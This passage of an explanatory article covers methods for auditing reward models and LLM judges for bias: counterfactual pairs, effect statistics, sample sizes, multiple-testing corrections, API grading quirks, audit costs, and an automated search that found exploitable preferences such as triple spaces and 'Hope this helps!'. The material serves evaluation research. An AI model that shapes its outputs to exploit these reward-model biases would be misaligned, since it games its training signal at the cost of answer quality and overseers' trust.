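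Length, position and formatting biased most of the judges. Reward models were especially vulnerable to the identity cues, and some that were accurate on the original pairs still had high BSRs. General-purpose language models did better than those trained specifically to judge. Zhou and colleagues suggest this may be because such training encourages reliance on superficial cues, but size could explain much of the difference. The specialised judges have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of similar size, had a BSR of 26.9%, worse than that of the best specialised judge. Zhou and colleagues also credit written reasoning with reducing bias, but Kimi-K2, which they don't list as a reasoning model, did nearly as well as o4-mini, which they do.

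A more serious limitation of the BSR is that it counts only changes from right to wrong. After the pairs were changed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 items and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only 93 items out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 correct answers and gained 118, a fall of about 22 points. Much of Claude's 10.2% BSR probably comes from close calls, where any rewording could change the answer in either direction.

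Zhou and colleagues report both counts and use McNemar's test to check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. They do for Claude, so the bias is real, but it is much smaller than the BSR suggests. The net change is also imperfect, because a bias toward formatting and a bias against emotional language would partly cancel in the total, so it is best to report both counts for each bias separately.

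### Comparing models whose scores have different scales

A reward model's scores contain more information than the choice between two answers, but average score gaps can't be compared directly across models because each model has its own scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, scored sentences about people in various occupations with only the pronoun changed. The average size of the gap between the female and male versions was 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. This doesn't mean Eurus is thirteen thousand times as biased, because its scores spread over a much wider range.

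The Bradley-Terry formula converts any score gap into a probability, but we can't rely on its scale across models because developers use different training objectives, and ArmoRM builds its score by combining 19 separate ratings. Under the formula, a gap of 27 would mean near-certainty that people prefer one pronoun, and a gap of 0.002 would mean a 50.05% probability, but neither is a believable forecast of human choices.

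An auditor needs a statistic that stays the same when someone adds a constant to all of a model's scores or multiplies them by a positive number. There are three common ones:

- The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher.
- The log-odds is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. It is 0 at a win rate of 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, and is negative when the version with the attribute usually loses.
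- Cohen's d is an effect size. For paired data it is usually the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

In the invented example below, each row shows, for five answers, how much higher a model scores the bold version than the plain one.

| Score gaps | Average gap | Win rate | Log-odds | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.8 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| 200, 100, 100, 100, −100 | 80 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.73 |
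| 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |

The first two models differ only in scale, and all three statistics are the same for both. Under the third model, bold text wins just as often, but its one large loss cancels its four small wins. The win rate and the log-odds ignore the size of the gaps, so they are the same for all three models. This matters if the scores will be used to train a language model, because a training algorithm that uses the size of rewards would give bold text no advantage on average under the third model.

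The log-odds contains the same information as the win rate but spreads out values near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points can represent a large change. It is infinite at exactly 100%, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez cap the win rate just below that.

Cohen's d keeps the relative sizes but discards the units, and it can mislead when a preference is small and very regular. A model that adds between 0.009 and 0.011 to every bold answer has a very large d, even if good and bad answers typically differ by 5 points. Dividing by the spread of the model's ordinary scores would show how little that preference matters. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) does something similar by rescaling rewards within each prompt, using all the answers to that prompt. This scale is attractive for an auditor interested in training, because the bias has to outweigh the differences between those answers, but it requires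 several answers to every prompt.

Reber and colleagues used Cohen's d to compare attribute effects across reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used the log-odds for most of their bias tests. The log-odds depends only on which score is higher, so it stays the same under any order-preserving transformation of the scores, including one that squeezes high scores together. It also works for judges that give verdicts without scores. For reward models with real-valued scores, there is little reason not to report both a win rate and an effect size.

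### Are better reward models less socially biased?

Ghazaryan and Dönmez used their battery to test whether a model's rank on RewardBench is related to its social biases. *BiasScope* (2026) describes RewardBench as 2,985 items covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. None of these categories is devoted to social stereotypes.

The tests covered 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench results. Sixteen were dedicated reward models. Most of the others were language models trained directly on preference data. A reward can be calculated from the probabilities these models assign to an answer.

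The main stereotype test used 2,123 pairs from the StereoSet dataset. One item begins "My professor is a Hispanic man" and has two possible continuations, a stereotyped one about illegal immigration and one that describes him as a legal citizen. A positive log-odds means that the model usually gives a higher score to the continuation that goes against the stereotype.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had an almost perfectly neutral overall log-odds of −0.037 because opposite preferences cancelled out in the average. It chose the continuation against the stereotype in about 57% of pairs on race and 60% on religion, but in only 42% on occupation and 36% on gender. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the reverse.

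Different tests of the same bias also gave different results. ArmoRM showed no preference between male and female pronouns in the occupation sentences, with a log-odds of 0.033, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The tests measure different things, so a model can score "he" and "she" equally and still give higher scores to stereotyped behaviour. A battery with only one gender test would have missed this difference.

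As a control, the battery also pairs each stereotyped continuation with an irrelevant sentence. Four of the five closely studied models chose the stereotyped but relevant continuation in 87% to 95% of pairs, as a model that follows the context should. InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant one 56% of the time. It also had the best overall result on stereotypes, which suggests that it put avoiding sensitive content ahead of relevance. But when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it chose the irrelevant sentence only about 13% of the time, and its overall preference against stereotypes disappeared. The apparent trade-off therefore depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

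Ghazaryan and Dönmez then calculated rank correlations between RewardBench scores and the social tests, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Social measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.53 | 0.70 |
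| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Preference for female over male pronouns | −0.09 | −0.27 |

Models that rank higher on RewardBench do better on questions with agreed answers and on racial and religious stereotypes. Neither correlation for gender stereotypes is statistically significant, so a high rank doesn't assure that a model does well on them. The relationship for race and religion holds across the 24 models but disappears when models built on the same family of language model are compared with each other, so the choice of base model may explain most of it.

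For LLM judges, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds a much closer link between quality and bias. Across eight judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.957 with how often a judge changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. This correlation is partly built in, since a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. One of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

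### How many pairs does a test need?

Small preferences can get lost in the variation between pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts a standard sample-size calculation to language model evaluations. In its simplest paired form, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest average shift worth finding and s is the standard deviation of the paired score gaps. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will find a bias in an unbiased model 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a true shift of size δ 80% of the time.

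Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the auditor wants to detect a shift of 0.2 points. Then

n = 7.84 × 2.25 / 0.04 = 441

or about 440 pairs. Halving the shift to 0.1 points would quadruple the number to about 1,760. Only the ratio of the shift to the spread matters, so the calculation gives the same answer on any reward scale. Here the ratio, which is also Cohen's d, is 0.13.

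Pairing greatly reduces the number of answers needed to detect a shift. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it in general because it removes the variation that both sides of a comparison share. If the scores of individual answers in this example had a standard deviation of 3 points, finding the same shift by comparing two unrelated groups would take about 3,500 answers in each group.

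Using only wins and losses makes the test less sensitive. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 points produces a win rate of 55.3%, and detecting that takes about 700 pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had 78 pairs on religion, which gives 80% power only for win rates of about 66% or more. Of the five models they studied closely, only InternLM2-7B, at 67%, showed a statistically clear preference on religion. Skywork's 60% could also reflect a real preference, but 78 pairs are too few to establish it.

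All these figures assume independent pairs. Ten paraphrases of one question do not provide ten times the information, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. Small technical variations also limit how small an effect a battery can detect. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs in batches of a different size, 2% to 20% of the pronoun preferences changed, because many score gaps were close to zero.

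A non-significant result does not show that a model is unbiased. To support that claim, the auditor must decide beforehand how large a shift would be negligible, then show that the whole range of plausible shifts lies within that limit. This usually takes more pairs than detecting a bias does.

### Testing many biases at once

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no bias. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Zhou and colleagues report results for 195 combinations of model and bias across 18 models. If none of the models had any bias, tests at the 5% level would still flag about ten of these combinations on average.

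The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no bias) is below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes real biases harder to find. In the earlier example, the number of pairs needed for each bias rises from about 440 to about 770, and no test in JudgeBiasBench has more than 500 items.

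The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported biases, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The first k results count as findings.

For example, Ghazaryan and Dönmez report nine p-values for the correlations for their 24 models. Four are below 0.001, and the next three are 0.004 for race, 0.008 for religion and 0.073 for gender stereotypes. The Bonferroni limit is 0.0056, so race passes but religion and gender stereotypes fail. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, religion ranks sixth and passes its limit of 0.033, while gender stereotypes ranks seventh and still fails, with a limit of 0.039. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for a battery meant to identify biases worth investigating,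 but an auditor about to accuse a company of a particular bias should probably prefer Bonferroni.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, built this kind of correction into a battery of ten changes to prompts and answers, which they ran on 26 reward models. They convert each score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins, and use Cohen's d to measure how far that probability falls after a change. To get a p-value, they randomly reverse the signs of the differences many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. This test doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve, and often they did not. A model fails only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a margin chosen by the user, so a trivial effect doesn't count as a failure just because the sample is huge.

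On chat prompts, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in the better answer for 20 of the 26 models, and translation did so for 22. Chance alone would produce one or two such results for each change. However, the test only detects drops in confidence. Adding structure and formatting raised one Skywork model's confidence by almost half a standard deviation, and the battery does not flag this, although an auditor looking for formatting bias would want to know.

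Ranking models creates a multiple-testing problem too, since each claim that one model is less biased than another is another test. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction. On JudgeBiasBench, the 0.1-point difference between o4-mini and Kimi-K2 is too small to rank them.

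## What changes when the judge can be reached only through an API?

Double rewriting and batteries both work on an API judge, because they only require the auditor to submit answers and record scores. A separate model does the rewriting. However, the scores are harder to work with. An open reward model returns a real number that barely changes between runs. An API judge usually returns a whole number, may return a different one on the next call, and needs a grading prompt that can affect the result. Its owner can also change the model during the audit.

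### Whole-number grades

Suppose a judge computes an underlying score for each answer, such as 7.2, and prints the nearest whole number. Bold text raises every underlying score by 0.2. The table shows what an auditor would see for three sets of five answers.

| Underlying scores without bold | Printed without bold | Printed with bold | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6, 6.8, 7.0, 7.2, 7.4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0.2 |
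| 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| 7.35, 7.38, 7.40, 7.42, 7.45 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1.0 |

When the underlying scores are evenly spread, a shift of 0.2 changes the printed grade of one answer in five, so the average grade changes by the correct 0.2. When the scores cluster around 8.0, no grade changes and the bias goes undetected. When they cluster just below 7.5, every grade changes and the bias looks five times its real size. An auditor should therefore use answers of varied quality, since the scores of similar answers to similar prompts could easily cluster.

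Rounding has little effect when scores vary widely. It adds about 1/12 to the variance of each grade, and so about 1/6 to the variance of the gap between two grades. In the earlier sample-size example, where the gaps had a variance of 2.25, rounding would raise the variance to 2.42 and the number of pairs needed from about 440 to about 475.

Random variation between calls can even help. If a judge prints 7 on 60% of calls and 8 on the other 40%, repeated calls average about 7.4. If it instead always prints its most likely grade, every call returns 7, so repeated calls give no more information than one.

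### Grades near the maximum

Answers that already have the top grade cannot score higher, and they can make up a large share of a dataset. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave the top grade of 5 to more than half of the answers. If bold text raised the grades of the other answers by 0.2 points on average, the average effect across all answers would be less than 0.1 points.

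A maximum score also breaks RATE's additivity assumption. If bold text and correct spelling are each worth one point on a ten-point scale, and a plain answer with spelling mistakes gets a 9, then adding bold text and correcting the spelling raises the score by only one point.

| Spelling | Plain | Bold | Effect of bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mistakes | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Corrected by the rewriter | 10 | 10 | 0 |

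The bold answer with correct spelling would get an 11, but the scale stops at 10. RATE compares two rewrites, both with correct spelling, and both get a 10, so it estimates that bold text has no effect. The auditor can avoid this problem by starting with answers that the judge grades near the middle of the scale, or by using a stricter rubric (the description of what each grade means). The auditor should also report how many answers received the top grade.

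### A statistical model for grades

Averages of whole-number grades also assume that every step on the scale means the same thing. Moving from 5 to 6 might require a much larger improvement than moving from 9 to 10. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, use ordered logistic regression to avoid this assumption. The model places each answer at a point φ on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the boundaries, or cutpoints, between grades. The probability of a grade above j is

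P(grade > j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − c_j)))

where c_j is the cutpoint between grade j and the next one up. The value of φ is a sum of effects, such as how lenient the grader is, which language model wrote the answer and how hard the question is. An auditor could add a term for bold text. If φ is 1 and the cutpoint between 7 and 8 is also 1, the answer has a 50% chance of getting at least an 8. If the cutpoint between 9 and 10 is 4, it has a 4.7% chance of getting a 10. A bold effect of 0.5 raises these chances to 62.2% and 7.6%, so one effect can produce quite different changes in the printed grades.

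Dubois and colleagues estimate a range of plausible values for each effect. They suggest treating an effect as negligible if the whole range lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on the hidden scale.

The framework also covers pairwise verdicts, modeling the log-odds of choosing an answer as a function of which language models wrote the two answers, the grader, and the difference in length, with a separate length slope for each grader. A positive slope alone is weak evidence of length bias, because longer answers may also be better. Comparing the judge's slope with a human grader's helps, and counterfactual pairs would help more.

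All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, typically with a fictional researcher and her automated graders marking 100 answers. They show how to run the analysis but provide no evidence about any real judge. One example also shows how agreement statistics can mislead. The simulated graders agreed less than chance would predict, but agreement rose substantially once the analysis subtracted each grader's average leniency, because most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness rather than noise.

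### More repeats or more pairs?

Much of the variation between calls comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge graded 30 answers five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's grades averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

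A judge's scores can vary between runs even at temperature 0. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges grade 15 Thai bar exam answers three times each at that temperature. The average standard deviation was 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

If an auditor has n pairs and grades each answer k times, the variance of the average difference is

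Var = (σ_d² + 2σ_e² / k) / n

Here σ_d is the standard deviation of the true gaps across pairs, and σ_e is the standard deviation of repeated grades for one answer. The 2 appears because the grades of both answers in a pair vary. Repeating grades reduces only the second term, while adding pairs reduces both. The table gives the standard error (the square root of this variance) when σ_d and σ_e are both 1.

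| Pairs | Repeats per answer | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1,200 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 3 | 1,200 | 0.091 |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.141 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.077 |

If new pairs are free, using more pairs and grading each answer once is always best. Even unlimited repeats on 200 pairs could lower the standard error only to 0.071, which 600 pairs graded once reach with 1,200 calls.

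Repeats make sense when pairs are scarce or expensive. If making and checking a pair costs as much as m calls, the best number of repeats is about (σ_e / σ_d) × √m. For example, if the two standard deviations are equal and a pair costs as much as nine calls, the best number is about three.

Repeats are also necessary when the verdict on a single pair matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question. The medians for the two models were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of close comparisons caused most of the instability. A majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. An auditor estimating a judge's average preference would learn more by using those 11 calls on 11 different pairs.

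### Answer order

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer, and bases this on answer A winning the majority of verdicts on 21 of the 29 questions. This is weak evidence. According to the paper's methods, the order was random on each call, so A would not always have been first. Even if A was always first, it may have won because it was better.

To separate a preference for bold text from a preference for the first answer, the auditor has to submit every pair in both orders. Suppose the bold answer wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average is 0.90, which corresponds to a 71% win rate for bold text with no order effect. Half their difference, 0.49, is the advantage of coming first. This calculation assumes the two effects add on the log-odds scale.

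A strong order effect can hide other biases. A judge that always picks the first answer will give bold text a win rate of 50% across both orders and appear to have no preference about formatting. The auditor should therefore report the order effect next to the result for each attribute. Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order removes the close comparisons where a slight preference would be easiest to see.

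### The wording of the grading prompt

Small changes to a grading prompt can alter many grades. Li and colleagues tested this with five judges on four datasets, using a scale of 1 to 5 and a temperature of 0. Their standard prompt described the grades in ascending order. They reversed the order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled with a top grade. The table shows the percentage of grades that changed on the largest dataset, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 answers.

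| Judge | Reversed order | Letters | Roman numerals | Top-grade reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |

Most of these changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's grades up or down by an average of 0.29 points, so this figure doesn't show whether the judge became stricter. Li and colleagues compared each new prompt with one baseline run. Some grades might have changed even without a new prompt, since other judges' grades vary at temperature 0.

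The top-grade reference answer changed nearly half of GPT-4o's grades, but it also brought them closer to human grades. When the reference answer had a lower grade, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers that same grade.

Li and colleagues call these shifts "scoring bias", although they are not preferences for an attribute of the answer. If a new prompt lowers the scores of the plain and bold versions by half a point each, the measured effect of bold text stays the same. The audit's result would change only if the prompt changed the effect of bold text, as a rubric that asks for clear presentation might. Li and colleagues did not test for this. Wording may affect comparisons too. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of Yagubyan's cases, though these covered only ten questions and two judges.

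An auditor who knows which prompt a company uses should test the judge with it. Otherwise, the auditor should try several prompts and report the results for each separately.

### Earlier grades in the prompt

A judge's grade can also depend on grades it has already seen. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 through APIs, along with five open-weight models they ran themselves. The judges graded one fixed answer to each of 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

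Kapetanovic and colleagues gave each judge every answer under three conditions. The first prompt gave no history, the second described the answer as a revision, and the third added an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below the pass mark of 4 out of 5, so it contained no information about the answer. They made 100 calls for each combination of judge, task, condition and temperature, with four temperatures tested. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 returned a valid score.

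The table compares the prompt with a previous score to the prompt with no history for five of the judges.

| Judge | Average change in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
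| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, the whole interval was below zero. Grades fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and task with an average starting grade between 3 and 4.5, so the many answers that started with high grades and had more room to fall than to rise don't explain the result.

The experiment cannot show that the previous score alone caused the drop, because the same prompt also added an attempt number. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave similar grades whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, but on a summarisation task its grades rose with the previous score. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history did not reduce the drop on that summarisation task, and asking it to reason step by step increased it from 0.43 to 0.63.

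Repeating calls on the same tasks narrows the intervals only up to a point. Claude made about 8,000 calls in each condition, but its interval is still 0.9 points wide because there were only 20 tasks. Spreading the same number of calls over 500 tasks would have made the interval about five times narrower.

An auditor can avoid anchoring by starting a new conversation for every call and leaving out any history. But in a deployed system, the history may be part of what needs testing. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 messages that a company's compliance classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the errors when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was.

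### When the model changes during the audit

The owner of an API judge can change the model without changing its name. According to its *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI switched "chat-latest" to a new version three times between June and October 2026. In September, OpenAI also fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI announced these changes, but an auditor would have to detect an unannounced one from the scores.

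*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much grades can differ between versions. Twelve judges graded 977 Portuguese school essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' grades correlated similarly with human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages differed by up to 219 points.

| Change of version | Change in average grade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
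| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

These versions were openly named, but a silent switch between them would have had the same effect. On a ten-point scale, 133 points would be about 1.3, more than six times the 0.2-point shift in the earlier examples. If an auditor graded all the plain answers before such a change and all the bold ones after it, the judge would appear strongly biased against bold text. Grading the two answers in each pair close together, in random order, prevents this. A dated model version, if the owner offers one, is also safer than a name the owner can reassign to a different model.

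Regrading a fixed set of answers can reveal a change in the judge. Sunkavalli calculates that regrading 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift would have needed about 100. Regrading a fixed set of 12 essays also revealed that Sonnet 4 had become unavailable partway through the study.

Such checks detect changes in strictness, but a new version could be equally strict and still have a different preference for bold text. The fixed set should therefore include counterfactual pairs. Detecting a change in a preference takes more data than detecting a preference of the same size. If the two versions are scored on separate samples, each version needs about twice as many pairs.

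Newer models have replaced all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judges in these studies, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. DeepSeek has also replaced V3 and R1. The problems probably persist in some form, but Sunkavalli's results are a good reason not to apply the old numbers to new versions, since even neighbouring versions moved in opposite directions.

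### Scores from token probabilities

Where an API provides token probabilities, the auditor can avoid much of the rounding problem by using the judge's average grade:

expected score = Σ grade × P(grade)

Suppose a judge assigns a plain answer a 70% probability of grade 7 and 30% of grade 8, and assigns the bold version 55% and 45%. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.30 and 7.45. If the API returns these probabilities, one call per answer is enough to measure the 0.15 difference. If it returns only a grade sampled from them, the auditor would need about 180 calls per answer to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.05.

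The calculation works only if each grade is a single token. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' creative writing test, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 4 almost all the probability after seeing a previous score, yet its average grade was 4.36. It was presumably giving decimal grades such as 4.5, so an expected score calculated from the first digit alone would have been wrong. A scale of whole numbers from 1 to 9 avoids both decimals and the two-digit grade 10.

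Access to these probabilities is getting worse. GPT-4.1 provides them and is still listed in OpenAI's *Pricing*. A user in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports receiving them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, but not when the output has to follow a fixed format. GPT-6 Astra provides no token probabilities and doesn't let users set the temperature, according to OpenAI. The September announcement of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna doesn't mention token probabilities, so an auditor would need to test this with an API call.

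Google also seems to be dropping token probabilities from its newer models. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash do not. Without token probabilities, repeated calls are the only way to recover a leaning that the judge's printed grade does not show.

### What an audit costs

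An audit might test one API judge for bias towards five attributes: bold text, length, lists, flattery and a confident tone. The judge grades on a ten-point scale and returns no token probabilities. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 before rounding, detecting a shift of 0.2 requires about 700 pairs per attribute, according to the earlier sample-size formula with a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

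The audit could run as follows:

1. **Make the pairs.** A script adds or removes bold text. GPT-6 Sol rewrites 700 answers twice for each of the other four attributes, and paraphrases another 700 twice without changing any attribute.
2. **Run a pilot.** The judge grades 20 pairs per attribute five times. This gives estimates of σ_d and σ_e and shows how many answers get the top grade. If many do, the auditor changes the rubric or the answers before continuing.
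3. **Grade the main pairs.** The judge grades each answer once, in random order and in a new conversation.
4. **Grade the controls.** These are the 700 paraphrased pairs and 200 pairs with a known better answer.
5. **Compare answers directly.** The judge sees each main pair in both orders.
6. **Change the prompt.** The judge regrades 200 pairs per attribute with two reworded prompts. This is enough to notice a large change in a bias, but not a change of 0.2 points.
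7. **Check for updates.** The judge grades 100 fixed answers six times over the course of the audit.

The table uses OpenAI's prices from September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50. The estimates assume 500 output tokens per call, including hidden reasoning, and 1,000 input tokens per grading call, 1,400 per comparison and 600 per rewrite.

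| Step | Calls | Judge is GPT-6.1 Sol | Judge is GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with GPT-6 Sol | 7,000 | $43 | $43 |
| Pilot | 1,000 | $7 | $35 |
| Main grading | 7,000 | $49 | $245 |
| Controls | 1,800 | $13 | $63 |
| Comparisons in both orders | 7,000 | $55 | $273 |
| Reworded prompts | 4,000 | $28 | $140 |
| Checks for updates | 600 | $4 | $21 |
| Total | 28,400 | $199 | $820 |

The main uncertainty in the cost is how many tokens the judge uses for reasoning. Kapetanovic and colleagues' standard GPT-4.1 calls averaged 118 output tokens, but OpenAI does not let users turn off reasoning in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. If each call to the judge used 2,000 output tokens, the total would rise to about $520 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $2,425 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Batch service would halve the price of the GPT-6 Astra calls.

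Someone also has to read a sample of the rewrites to check that only the intended attribute changed. Reading 40 pairs per attribute at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, and paying for that time could easily cost more than all the calls to GPT-6.1 Sol.

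## Can scores alone reveal biases that nobody thought to test for?

A fixed set of tests finds only the biases its designers chose to test for. At least one leading reward model favours answers with three spaces between words. An audit for bold text, length, lists, flattery and confident tone would miss this preference, and so would JudgeBiasBench, because none of its 12 tests concerns spacing.

A search for unlisted biases has to propose candidate attributes and then test them. The tests can use counterfactual pairs, as before. Proposing candidates is harder, and the search can only find biases toward or against attributes that it proposes.

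### Evolving candidate biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy turn their definition of bias, an attribute that the reward model likes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dislikes, into a search. For each attribute A they measure two quantities:

R(A) = average of [reward with A − reward without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which Claude prefers the version with A, with ties counting as half

An attribute is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The search looks for attributes with R(A) as high and J(A) as low as possible.

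They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for how-to guides and questions about made-up events, and had a language model generate user prompts for each. The search then runs separately on each topic:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that might explain the scores. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores first, so that the best-rewarded answers look like the worst ones. This encourages the model to name undesirable traits. After merging similar proposals, the search keeps 64.
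3. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to a sample of answers, and the reward model scores the results. The search drops up to 40% of the attributes, starting with the lowest R(A).
4. Claude compares the versions with and without each remaining attribute. The search drops up to 30%, starting with the highest J(A).
5. The search keeps the 16 attributes closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the attributes that no other attribute beats on both measures.
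6. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the old and new attributes go back to step 3. Ten attributes remain after five rounds.

Wang and colleagues retested the remaining candidates on new prompts with three rewriters, corrected for multiple tests, removed duplicates, and kept only the biases they considered undesirable. This left 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude.

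The candidates ranged from ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" to refusing to help with wrongdoing and then describing the mistakes that get people caught. The strangest was the preference for triple spaces, which the search found in answers about politics. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, but one had a typo, and the search worked its way from typos to spacing:

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Claude prefers it |
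|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so neither was a bias. The search probably kept them because Claude judged them so unfavourably that few other attributes could beat them on both measures. A search that kept only attributes the reward model rewarded would have discarded them and might never have reached triple spaces.

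This bias may do little harm in practice, because a language model that never writes triple spaces during training never gets the extra reward for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is hard to predict which biases a language model will come across as training changes its answers.

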